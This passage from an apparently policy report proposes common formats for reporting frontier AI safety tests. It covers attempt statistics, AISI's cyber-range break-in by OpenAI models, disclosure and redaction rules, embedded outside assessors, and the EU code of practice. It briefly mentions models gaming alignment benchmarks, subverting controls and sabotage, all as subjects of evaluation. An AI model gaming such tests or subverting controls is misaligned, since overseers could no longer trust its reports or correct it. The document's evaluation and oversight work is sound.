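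A reader can't always convert one figure into the other. The 89% figure holds only if the model has the same 20% chance on every task. If the model instead always solves two of ten tasks and never solves the other eight, its average on a single attempt is still 20%, but it also solves only 20% of the tasks within ten attempts. An average of 20% on one attempt is therefore compatible with anything from 20% to 89% within ten. Developers should report the number of successes on each task, so that readers can work out both figures.

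Stating the basic conditions takes very little space. The UK's AI Security Institute, or AISI, has a caption on one of its charts explaining that models had five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.)

### When a model never succeeds

A model that succeeds at a task 3% of the time would fail 50 trials in a row about one time in five, so a report shouldn't conclude from 50 failures alone that a model can't do the task.

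When all 50 trials fail, the usual practice is to report the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of 50 straight failures is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, which is the 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick estimate, in this case 6%.

A model that succeeds on 5.8% of attempts has a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. A developer could therefore truthfully report no successes in 50 trials of a model that would give a persistent attacker almost even odds of success.

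The bound also determines what a developer can claim about a threshold. If the developer has promised to act once the success rate reaches 5%, 50 failures in 50 trials are not quite enough to rule out that rate, but 59 in 59 would be. Ruling out a rate of 1% takes 299 failures in 299 trials. A developer can often run an automated test that many times, but usually not a laboratory trial with human novices, so it will often have to report that it could not rule the threshold out.

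The standard would also have to specify the method of calculation. The 5.8% is a one-sided bound, which only limits how high the true rate might be. A common two-sided 95% interval for the same 50 failures has an upper limit of 7.1%. Whichever method the developer uses, 50 attempts at a single task provide little evidence about any other task.

### The Zero Energy result

On 1 December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). The network belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive research. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) explains that, unlike an earlier range, Zero Energy had no planted way in. The models had to recover a scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research systems, and did so without human help in every completed run.

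AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so that result doesn't mean that anyone with a ChatGPT account can now break into a well-defended company. A report that left out the test conditions could give that impression. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI used a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, between 10 and 13 November.

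GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, so we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is above about 78%. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. A rule that developers must explain abandoned tests should also cover individual runs, because a run stopped by a server crash can reasonably be excluded, but a run that exhausted its budget should count as a failure. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. If it also had 12 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

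The result depended heavily on how much effort the model was allowed. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI had applied the limit of 2.5 million tokens from its shorter hacking tasks, a typical run would have ended about 3% of the way through, and the model would probably have looked harmless. The "five hours" in Constantin's headline was the fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of the median.

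Zorz also lists the faults and limits that AISI disclosed:

- The network had automated security software, but no people or AI systems responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a Windows protection that worked badly in the simulation.
- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A badly configured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and reach protected services directly.

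All four probably made the attack easier. But AISI thought that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the models' results, so the test does not show the upper limit of their abilities either. The comparison between models is more reliable than the absolute result, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably faced the same flawed network and still failed. AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's judgement that both newer models had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking.

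Findings from Irregular, a security company, seem to contradict AISI's. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". Zero Energy was also hardened, but the two testers may not mean the same thing by the word. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on evasion (avoiding detection), which suggests that the missing defenders mattered.

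GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% on Irregular's simulated network attacks but never solved Zero Energy. An official told only that the model "scored 94% on network attacks" would have badly misjudged how it would do on AISI's network.

### What existing templates ask for

At least three organisations have published templates that cover some of the ten fields, and a group could start from these.

STREAM, proposed by McCaslin and colleagues in 2025, is the closest to a standard format for reporting a single test. McCaslin and colleagues work at organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM has 28 criteria in six categories, from the relevance of the threat to the interpretation of the results, and includes a three-page form. The criteria are for assessing how well a developer describes a test, not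 the quality of the test itself. The first version covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method) on chemical and biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues expect it to extend easily to other subjects.

The Model Documentation Form in the EU code of practice covers a model's name, release date, size, licence, training data and energy use, among other things, but has no field for safety tests. Developers of the most capable models describe their tests in a second document, the Model Report, which is mostly a list of topics to cover in prose.

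NIST's templates are much broader. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026) offers a template for any AI model, from a large chatbot to a small program that predicts sales. NIST published this draft in July 2026 and plans to pass the final version to standards committees. The basic template has eight main fields, and a more detailed "default profile" divides them into subfields.

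| Field | NIST default profile | EU Model Report | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Recommended if outsiders can use the model | Yes | Yes |
| What the test measures | Recommended | Yes, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs | Yes, with a sample question and answer |
| Tasks and attempts | Number of tasks optional, attempts not mentioned | Tasks, but not the number of attempts | Both |
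| Tools and effort | No separate field | Yes | Yes |
| Safeguards | Outside its scope | Yes | Yes |
| Human baseline | No separate field | Where applicable | Yes, or a reason for not having one |
| Uncertainty | Optional | Not listed for test scores | Yes |
| Threshold | No separate field | Yes, as part of the case for release | Yes, as results that would rule an ability in or out |
| Who ran the test | Optional, for outside testers | Yes | Only for those who graded the answers |
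| Known faults | No separate field | Not listed separately | Partly, through changes to a test's usual method |

STREAM covers the most fields, but its checklist does not include who ran the test, which is a strange gap in a standard meant to build trust. None of the three templates has a field for faults such as the one involving AISI's router.

The random samples in the EU's Model Report are a good idea because they prevent a developer from choosing the most flattering transcripts. Five samples are enough to catch common problems but not rare ones. If a fault such as an unnoticed refusal affects one transcript in 20, five random samples have only a 23% chance of including one. The code allows the AI Office to ask for more samples.

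The only main field required in the NIST draft's basic template is the one identifying the model, so a developer could comply fully without mentioning any tests. Amironesei and Dunietz made the template flexible because it has to work for organisations of every kind. They also define a model as its architecture and numerical parameters, which leaves out filters that check its answers. They say there is too little published work on documenting whole AI systems to support a standard. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems when NIST published an earlier outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*.

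However, the draft lets anyone write a profile for a particular use. A profile can add fields and make optional ones compulsory, as long as it doesn't contradict the basic template. A convened group could write a profile for safety tests, take most of its questions from STREAM, and add fields for safeguards, testers and faults. That would be quicker than inventing a format, and a developer could use the same document for its customers and the regulator.

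### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it considered, 16 were at least partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. No report gave an example question, full details of how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or concrete conditions under which its conclusions would be wrong.

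Coverage of individual tests was patchier. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. The figures were 11 of 23 for the Claude report and 5 of 19 for the Gemini report.

The omissions changed what readers could learn. OpenAI gave o3 and an earlier model, o1, a multiple-choice test on problems in virology laboratories, and both scored 59%. The test's creators later used their recommended version, in which a model must pick every correct answer instead of just one. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, an improvement in a potentially dangerous skill that the easier version had not shown.

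Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison was still imperfect because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test than the model had.

All three reviewers had helped write STREAM. The companies published their reports before STREAM existed, so low marks are not evidence that the companies ignored it. But the reviewers chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available, so other companies' reports were probably worse.

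Broader reviews found similar gaps. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. The average was 40, down from 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret because the index had changed many of its indicators and added companies. Companies usually published their test results but said little about their methods, and rarely gave enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions. A model trained on the answers can score well without having the skill being tested, so the group might add this overlap to the field for known faults.

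For *Evaluation Cards* (2026), Reuel, Chim and colleagues gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat a test, such as the limit on answer length, was missing in 96.5% of cases. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually had nothing to check it against. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time.

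Those figures describe AI testing in general, including many tests of ordinary skills such as mathematics. They may also overstate the gaps, since automated collection can miss details in a developer's long PDF. But where a developer and an outsider both reported on the same test, the outsiders filled in 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers none, so experience with testing evidently doesn't make developers record their settings.

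Developers that release their weights seem no better. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that safety sections often relied on warnings such as "may generate harmful content" without describing the tests or the failures testers saw. The amount of safety information in a document depended more on which company wrote it than on how popular the model was. This suggests that company habits matter more than user demand, and a common form could change those habits.

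### Fixed fields or free narrative

Fixed fields make omissions obvious, because readers can see an empty box. In a 200-page narrative, hardly anyone will notice that the developer never mentioned how many attempts the model had. Fixed fields also let readers find the same fact in the same place in every report.

Fixed fields only work if somebody thinks of the question in advance. Nobody designing a form would have thought to ask whether a router let the model pose as a machine inside the network. AISI needed several sentences to explain that fault, and a tick next to "configuration error" would have been useless. Fixed fields can also encourage developers to do only what the form asks for. And a form designed for multiple-choice tests works badly for a network attack, which is why STREAM's first version leaves out trials with human volunteers and open-ended attempts to misuse a model.

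The group could therefore use fixed fields for whatever testers can count or name, and free text for faults and for the reasoning behind the conclusion. All tests would share the ten fields, and each type of test would have a short supplement. In the supplement for trials with human volunteers, for example, testers would need to state how they recruited the volunteers.

The group would also have to decide whether developers may leave fields blank. Reuel and colleagues allow blanks because earlier forms that people had to fill in by hand never became popular, and because a partial record is still useful. That makes sense for a voluntary scheme. When the law requires a report, however, a blank is a problem because it could mean that the developer did not do something, does not know or would rather not say. Each field should therefore contain an answer, "not done", "not known" or "withheld".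 The rules on when developers may withhold an answer would have to be negotiated separately.

Vague questions would undo much of the benefit of a common format. STREAM asks whether a report describes the testers' techniques "in sufficient detail", and people can disagree about what is sufficient. Reed and colleagues had two analysts assess most tests separately, then held meetings to resolve their differences, and in a few cases still had to take a majority vote. Researchers can work that way, but companies need questions with definite answers, such as what instructions the model received, which tools it had and how many hours the testers spent.

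### Data files and prose

A regulator could receive this information as a written document or as a data file that software can read. If 15 developers each ran 30 tests on four versions of their models in a year, they would produce 1,800 reports. An official could read the most worrying ones but could not compare them all by hand. With data files, the official could use a simple search to find which models had improved fastest or which developers had started using fewer attempts.

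Data files needn't add much work. Testing software already records many of the details, and Reuel and colleagues draw on a shared format into which the records of several common testing tools can be converted, including those of Inspect, which AISI developed. Even if a tester took an hour to fill in each form by hand, the forms for 30 tests would take 30 hours, far less than the 83 that BIS allowed for each quarterly report.

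Software needs consistent names, though. Reuel and colleagues found the same model listed as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" and "OpenAI GPT-4", which a computer would treat as three models. Tests have the same problem. In one example, a score of 0.994 for GPT-5 on MATH, a well-known set of mathematics problems, came from the advanced questions in a 500-question version. The group would need to agree on a list of identifiers for models and tests, and somebody would have to maintain it.

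A bigger risk is that data files make misleading comparisons easy. Sorting a spreadsheet by score would rank a model that scored 89% in ten attempts above one that scored 20% in a single attempt. The test conditions should therefore be in the same file as the score, and the regulator's software should warn users when two results come from different numbers of attempts, tools or safeguards. Reuel and colleagues have built such a warning into their system.

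Officials would still need prose to understand why the developer thinks the model is safe to release. If the developer writes the prose and the data separately, they may not match, especially after late corrections. The developer should generate the summary table in its written report from the data file, so that correcting the data also corrects the table.

Before adopting the form, the group should try it on a few finished tests. For each test, two people who did not run it could independently fill in the form from the same records. If one enters "50 attempts" and the other "five tasks, ten attempts each", the group needs to rewrite that question.

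## Agreeing good practice in testing, withholding and sharing

A developer could fill in every field of the template and still have run a poor test, so the group has to agree on testing methods as well. It also has to agree on what a developer may withhold from each reader. Testing methods are unsettled mainly because the science is young. More research won't settle the rules on withholding, because participants want different things.

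### Ready or only common

Companies often report scores on alignment benchmarks, which are meant to reveal whether a model would deceive or resist the people in charge of it. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game these benchmarks. Making one of them compulsory would make the problem worse.

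A practice is ready to standardise if it meets three conditions. Someone who repeats the test on the same model should get a similar result. More than one team should have used the method, including at least one that did not help invent it. Testers should also know how the method fails, so that they can check for and report those failures. Recording the exact version of a model easily meets all three conditions. Alignment benchmarks do not meet the third, because nobody has a reliable way to tell when a model has gamed one.

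Cotra thinks much of the current talk about outsiders "verifying" safety claims is premature, because companies rarely make structured claims that anyone could verify. This is a good argument against standardising a method for proving that a model is safe, but a weaker one against standardising what testers must disclose about their existing methods.

### The federal draft on uplift

On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published a first draft of guidance on measuring uplift, which is how much AI adds to what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, a term NIST now uses for advanced AI.) Its title describes only progress "towards" best practices, as did that of an earlier draft on automated tests. The announcement of that earlier draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices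 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

Uplift is harder to measure than a benchmark score because the test requires human participants. In a simple trial, researchers randomly divide volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, such as a harmless laboratory procedure that resembles a step in making a pathogen. One group can use only the internet, and the other can use both the internet and the model. The uplift is the difference between their success rates.

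Small trials are unreliable. Suppose using a model doubles people's success rate from 10% to 20%. With 20 volunteers in each group, about one trial in four would show the group with the model doing no better than the group without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 200 volunteers in each group. By the time a second team had recruited 400 people to check the result, the developer might have replaced the model.

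Uplift trials therefore don't yet meet the condition on repeatable results. Several teams have run them, but with different tasks and volunteers, so one team's figure is a poor check on another's. The ways these trials can go wrong are better understood. Volunteers in the control group may secretly use AI, novices may not know how to get good help from a model, and paid volunteers may give up sooner than a determined attacker would. A group could standardise how testers report these problems well before it could standardise trial design.

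### Must, should and may

Standards writers have a simple way of covering methods at different stages of readiness. "Must" (ISO writes "shall") marks something that anyone claiming to follow the standard has to do. "Should" marks a recommendation. The Internet Engineering Task Force explains it as a rule that people can have good reasons to break, provided they have understood the consequences. "May" marks an option. A text on uplift trials could use the three words like this:

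| Word | Example | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Must | State how many volunteers started, finished and dropped out of each group | Every tester can do it, and hiding dropouts can reverse a result |
| Must | State what the control group could use | The result means little without it |
| Should | Assign volunteers to groups at random | It is the soundest method, but pointless with three expert virologists |
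| Should | Choose the number of volunteers before starting | A serious safety problem can justify stopping early |
| May | Replace a dangerous task with a harmless one | Nobody knows how well success on one predicts success on the other |

A developer can ignore a "should", much as companies could ignore the facial recognition text that "encouraged" them to "consider" things. To prevent this, the standard could require developers to explain any departure from a recommendation. It could also specify what evidence would turn a "should" into a "must", such as similar results from two unconnected teams. Participants who wanted a stricter rule could then collect that evidence.

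None of these words can settle a dispute about secrecy. If developers "should" publish bad results, they can still withhold them and explain why, and the developer with the worst results will have the most reason to prepare an explanation.

### Who may see what

What a tester or developer should withhold depends on who is reading. Almost nobody should see a working recipe for a nerve agent, while details of a training run mostly need protecting from competitors. Test questions need protecting from the developer, which could otherwise train its model on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets particularly badly. It explores cryptography and special hardware as ways to test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other. In the meantime, a regulator could simply keep the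 test questions itself.

The scheme from Kolt and colleagues is a form of differential disclosure, in which government sees everything while rivals and outside experts see only part of it. A developer therefore doesn't have to choose between telling everybody and telling nobody. But outside experts would find it harder to qualify, because Kolt and colleagues would require them to maintain "highly effective information security", which a university laboratory may manage but a nonprofit with five staff probably can't. Most of those who qualify could be experts who already work for governments or developers. The records on risks would also include the code and data behind safety tests, so a rival that received them could train for the same tests. The group should give rivals only a test's results, not its questions.

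Labels on documents can help people follow such rules. Cybersecurity teams use the Traffic Light Protocol to mark how widely information may be shared. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is labelled "TLP:CLEAR", which means recipients can share it freely. The agencies also treat notifying government and informing the public as separate practices, so a developer can notify government while it is still deciding what is safe to publish.

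Under a reciprocity rule, only developers that contribute reports receive them. This prevents free-riding, but it also keeps warnings from the developers that may need them most. Suppose one company discovers that a common training method teaches models to hide their mistakes. A small laboratory that uses the method but has never filed a report would not hear about it, and its customers would bear the risk. Reciprocity makes sense for routine results, but urgent warnings should go to every developer that could have the same problem.

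A developer might report more candidly if the other recipients couldn't see its name. But there are few frontier developers, and if only three have a model capable of what a report describes, a rival has at least a one-in-three chance of guessing which one wrote it. In early December 2026, an anonymous report of a model breaking into AISI's hardest simulated network would have been easy to trace to OpenAI, whose models were the only ones known to have done it. Removing names also prevents readers from noticing that five similar reports came from one company. The regulator should keep a record of the names, look for such patterns itself and pass readers' questions to the developer.

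A liability safe harbour is a legal promise that reporting something won't expose the reporter to certain penalties or lawsuits. It would address the worry, which IAPS raised in 2024, that a company could suffer for sharing information. If the promise is too generous, a developer could behave recklessly and then escape the consequences by reporting it. A better version would protect the act of reporting but leave the conduct punishable on other evidence. The group can recommend such a rule but can't create it. An agency may be able to waive its own penalties, but stopping a customer from using a report in court would normally take legislation.

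### METR's assessment of Anthropic

A recent assessment by METR, the nonprofit that tests frontier models, shows how hard it is to apply these ideas. METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and talked to researchers. It did not try the unreleased models itself. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as three.

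METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic let METR share METR's highest-level conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the information they were meant to protect.

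Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If AI-assisted research is dangerous because it moves too fast, publishing the techniques that speed it up could add to the danger. But a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would redact the same passages. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave both safety and competition as reasons for the redactions, and acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

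Under Kolt and colleagues' categories, details of training runs would go only to government, while evidence of a dangerous ability would also go to outside experts and other developers. Evidence that Anthropic's models are speeding up their own development fits both categories, so the categories don't settle who should receive it. If the group treats it as evidence of danger, reciprocal sharing would require Anthropic to give it to the companies it wants to keep it from. The most practical answer is to give the full evidence to government and a few independent experts, and to give rivals only the conclusion and how uncertain it is.

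Secrecy also slows research. One part of METR's analysis used a composite benchmark score, which had risen at about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks could move that estimate anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Other researchers might be able to narrow that range if they could see the evidence METR used to weigh the possibilities. Without it, they can't repeat the assessment, and its method can't become ready for a standard.

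### What the August report left out

Anthropic had described the same acceleration in a risk report in August. In the public version, the company wrote that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

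The difference matters because Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this risk. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

The statement "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of a figure of 1.97. A rule about blacking out words would not have caught the problem, because Anthropic had left out its uncertainty rather than a secret. The group could fix this by adding one sentence to the standard: the public version of a report may contain less evidence than the private version, but it must not express more confidence. Developers would have to reveal almost no trade secrets to comply, and any reviewer with both versions could check whether they had.

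A developer can also withhold evidence without redacting anything. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comments on. Anthropic's report still relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey that it only summarised. METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A standard should therefore require developers to list the evidence behind each main conclusion, including any they withhold.

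### What outside assessors may publish

In October Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. Evaluators would see that information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reports that the company cannot veto what they publish, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). That sounds narrower than a right to redact anything non-public, but the November assessment showed that a company's redactions can leave every main conclusion in place and still remove most of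 what readers need to check those conclusions.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements for four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its chief executive had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that OpenAI has fallen short of the promise, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that the company acted voluntarily. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some.

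Two of the four have described their publication terms in detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, for which Transluce accepts no payment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) covers a four-month study of whether models try to subvert the controls on them. The table compares these terms with those of two earlier evaluations, the November assessment of Anthropic and METR's (2026) June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

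| Assessor | What the developer can block or ask to remove | What the assessor can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR at OpenAI, June | Conclusions about risk that depend on non-public information | That OpenAI had this right |
| METR at Anthropic, November | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
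| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected its conclusions, and which requests for access OpenAI declined |

The June terms were the weakest on paper. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the company's review. It still warned readers not to mistake the evaluation for robust formal oversight. A standard should not rely on a company's goodwill when the company has a legal right to act unreasonably.

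The ban on publishing results about internal-only models would matter most in an emergency. METR's finding about Anthropic relied partly on scores from unreleased models, which METR could not have published under Transluce's terms with OpenAI. Transluce can send its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That ensures someone with authority sees them, but the committee belongs to the organisation under review. Under a joint standard, the regulator could receive the same unredacted copy.

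Mowshowitz quotes Apollo describing an unusual rule in its terms, under which it can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI if an assessor misunderstands a casual remark. It also gives the company some control over whether an employee's warning is published, though Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also provides for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. These are useful while engineers repair a security flaw, but they need a maximum length.

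A group could combine the best of these terms into a minimum for outside assessments:

- The developer can't remove or change a conclusion.
- Each redaction shows its general reason, such as security or trade secrets.
- The assessor can say how much each conclusion depends on redacted evidence.
- The regulator receives the unredacted report at the same time as the developer.
- Commercial redactions expire after a year unless the developer justifies them again.

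Developers will probably resist the last two most. The expiry date is worth arguing for, because a training method that is valuable this year may be common knowledge the next. The group may not need to write anything new for the rest of an assessor's working conditions. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### Writing rules for secrets in an open group

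An open group can write most of these rules without seeing any secrets. Its members could work from invented reports about an imaginary model, including details such as a pathogen and a training method, and decide which lines the regulator, a rival and the public should each see. If a nonprofit wanted to publish a line and a security official objected, they could argue about it openly because the details would be false.

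Invented reports contain only the problems their writers think to include, and a developer might contribute examples in which every redaction is obviously justified. Real reports also contain awkward material, such as the Anthropic redactions that METR could hardly describe. A small subgroup with security clearances or confidentiality agreements could test the draft rules on real reports and tell the full group how well the rules worked. It might report, for instance, that the rules gave the wrong answer for three of 20 redacted passages, two of them because "trade secret" was defined too broadly.

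OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who work inside the company, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Similar control over the subgroup would let developers choose their critics, so the regulator should do the screening. It should give written reasons for any refusal and include at least one nonprofit and one independent tester. Government clearances can take months and often exclude foreign citizens, so confidentiality agreements are preferable where the material is commercial and not classified.

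Some details have to stay secret even after the group has finished, such as examples of test answers that would help someone make a weapon. The regulator could keep them in a confidential annex. The public text would state what kind of material the annex contains, who can change it and when it expires. The regulator could also publish a cryptographic hash of the annex, a short code that changes if anybody alters the document, so that an auditor could later check that it was the version the subgroup approved. The annex should not contain definitions or report fields. The White House kept both secret, along with the rest of its August framework.

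Critics can fairly object that outsiders would then be approving an annex they can't see. The outsiders' names would lend credibility to the whole standard, including any loopholes in the annex. If a nonprofit later criticised the annex, others would reply that the nonprofit had voted for it.

The usual reply is that outsiders would approve the rules for using the annex and rely on people they trust to check its contents. This can work. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR had read the unredacted report, and its review covered the redactions as well as the company's argument, so readers who couldn't see the missing passages at least had an outside opinion on them. But METR's review of the February report on automated research did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out, so the subgroup's instructions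 need to include that question explicitly.

The reply is convincing for an annex of dangerous examples, because the public rules still make sense without them. It is much less convincing if the annex contains the threshold at which a developer must report, since that number could make the public rules almost meaningless. Outsiders should refuse to approve a text with a secret threshold. If a regulator believes it needs one, it should set it on its own authority and leave the group's name off it.

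## The European code of practice as a test of a large process

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the closest example of a regulator convening many parties to agree on what frontier developers should report. The EU AI Office ran the process from July 2024 to July 2025. About 1,000 people took part, but thirteen independent experts wrote the text.

### What Article 56 required

The AI Act gives every provider of a general-purpose model some duties on documentation and copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act describes all these duties in very general terms.

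European standards bodies would normally have worked out the details. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains why they could not do so here. The duties would apply a year after the Act came into force, few companies had the necessary expertise, and the science of AI safety was still young. Lawmakers therefore told the AI Office, in Article 56, to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* reprints the article, and three of its provisions shaped what followed:

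- The AI Office could invite developers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code. Civil society, academics and other companies "may support the process".
- The code should contain commitments and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measures of how well a commitment is working. Companies should report regularly to the AI Office on what they had done.
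- The code had to be ready by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August 2025, the Commission could impose common rules itself, subject to a vote by a committee of national governments.

The last provision gave developers a reason to bargain, because stalling would not have let them avoid rules. NTIA's facial recognition talks had lacked that incentive.

Accounts differ on what a developer gains by signing. MediaLaws describes a legal presumption that the company complies with the Act. CSIS expects a similar effect but notes that only formal European standards can create such a presumption. The code's drafters wrote that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In practice, a signatory can point to the code when the AI Office asks how it complies, while other developers have to show compliance some other way.

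### Who took part and who wrote

According to CSIS, the AI Office first planned to work in private but opened the process after public and political pressure. On 30 July 2024 it invited people to apply to take part and opened a consultation. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the online kick-off on 30 September. The AI Office divided them into four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing systemic risk, technical ways to reduce that risk, and governance inside companies.

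The AI Office also appointed five chairs and eight vice-chairs. Digital Watch's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists them and the selection criteria, which included expertise and having no financial interests. The best known were Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair, had co-written the disclosure scheme of Kolt and colleagues, and two other vice-chairs, Anka Reuel and Marta Ziosi, have since published research on AI reporting. So a good part of the expert literature on this subject comes from people who helped write the code.

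| Date | Step | Written input |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Call for participants and consultation | 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 submissions |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 submissions |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Comments until 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline, which the drafters missed | |
| 10 July 2025 | Final code | |

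MediaLaws explains that participants could comment on each draft by answering polls during a video meeting, submitting questions through an online form, filling in a questionnaire, or asking to speak. The organisers chose the speakers in advance and allowed ten at each meeting of about 300 people.

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) lists five meetings in one week of January, because the first group discussed transparency and copyright on separate days. Three such rounds would provide 150 speaking slots for about 1,000 people. Anyone with a detailed argument would normally have had to put it in writing.

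The drafters had little time to read the comments they received. Comments on the first draft closed on 28 November, and the second draft came out three weeks later. Reading all 354 submissions in that time meant getting through about 17 a day while also revising the text. The next round took longer, and the third draft came out about three weeks late.

Developers also met the chairs in separate workshops, which began on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The Commission explained that developers were the "main addressees" of the code. Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management nonprofit SaferAI, said in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* that there were more than ten of these workshops. The AI Office promised to share the minutes with all participants.

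### Complaints from both sides

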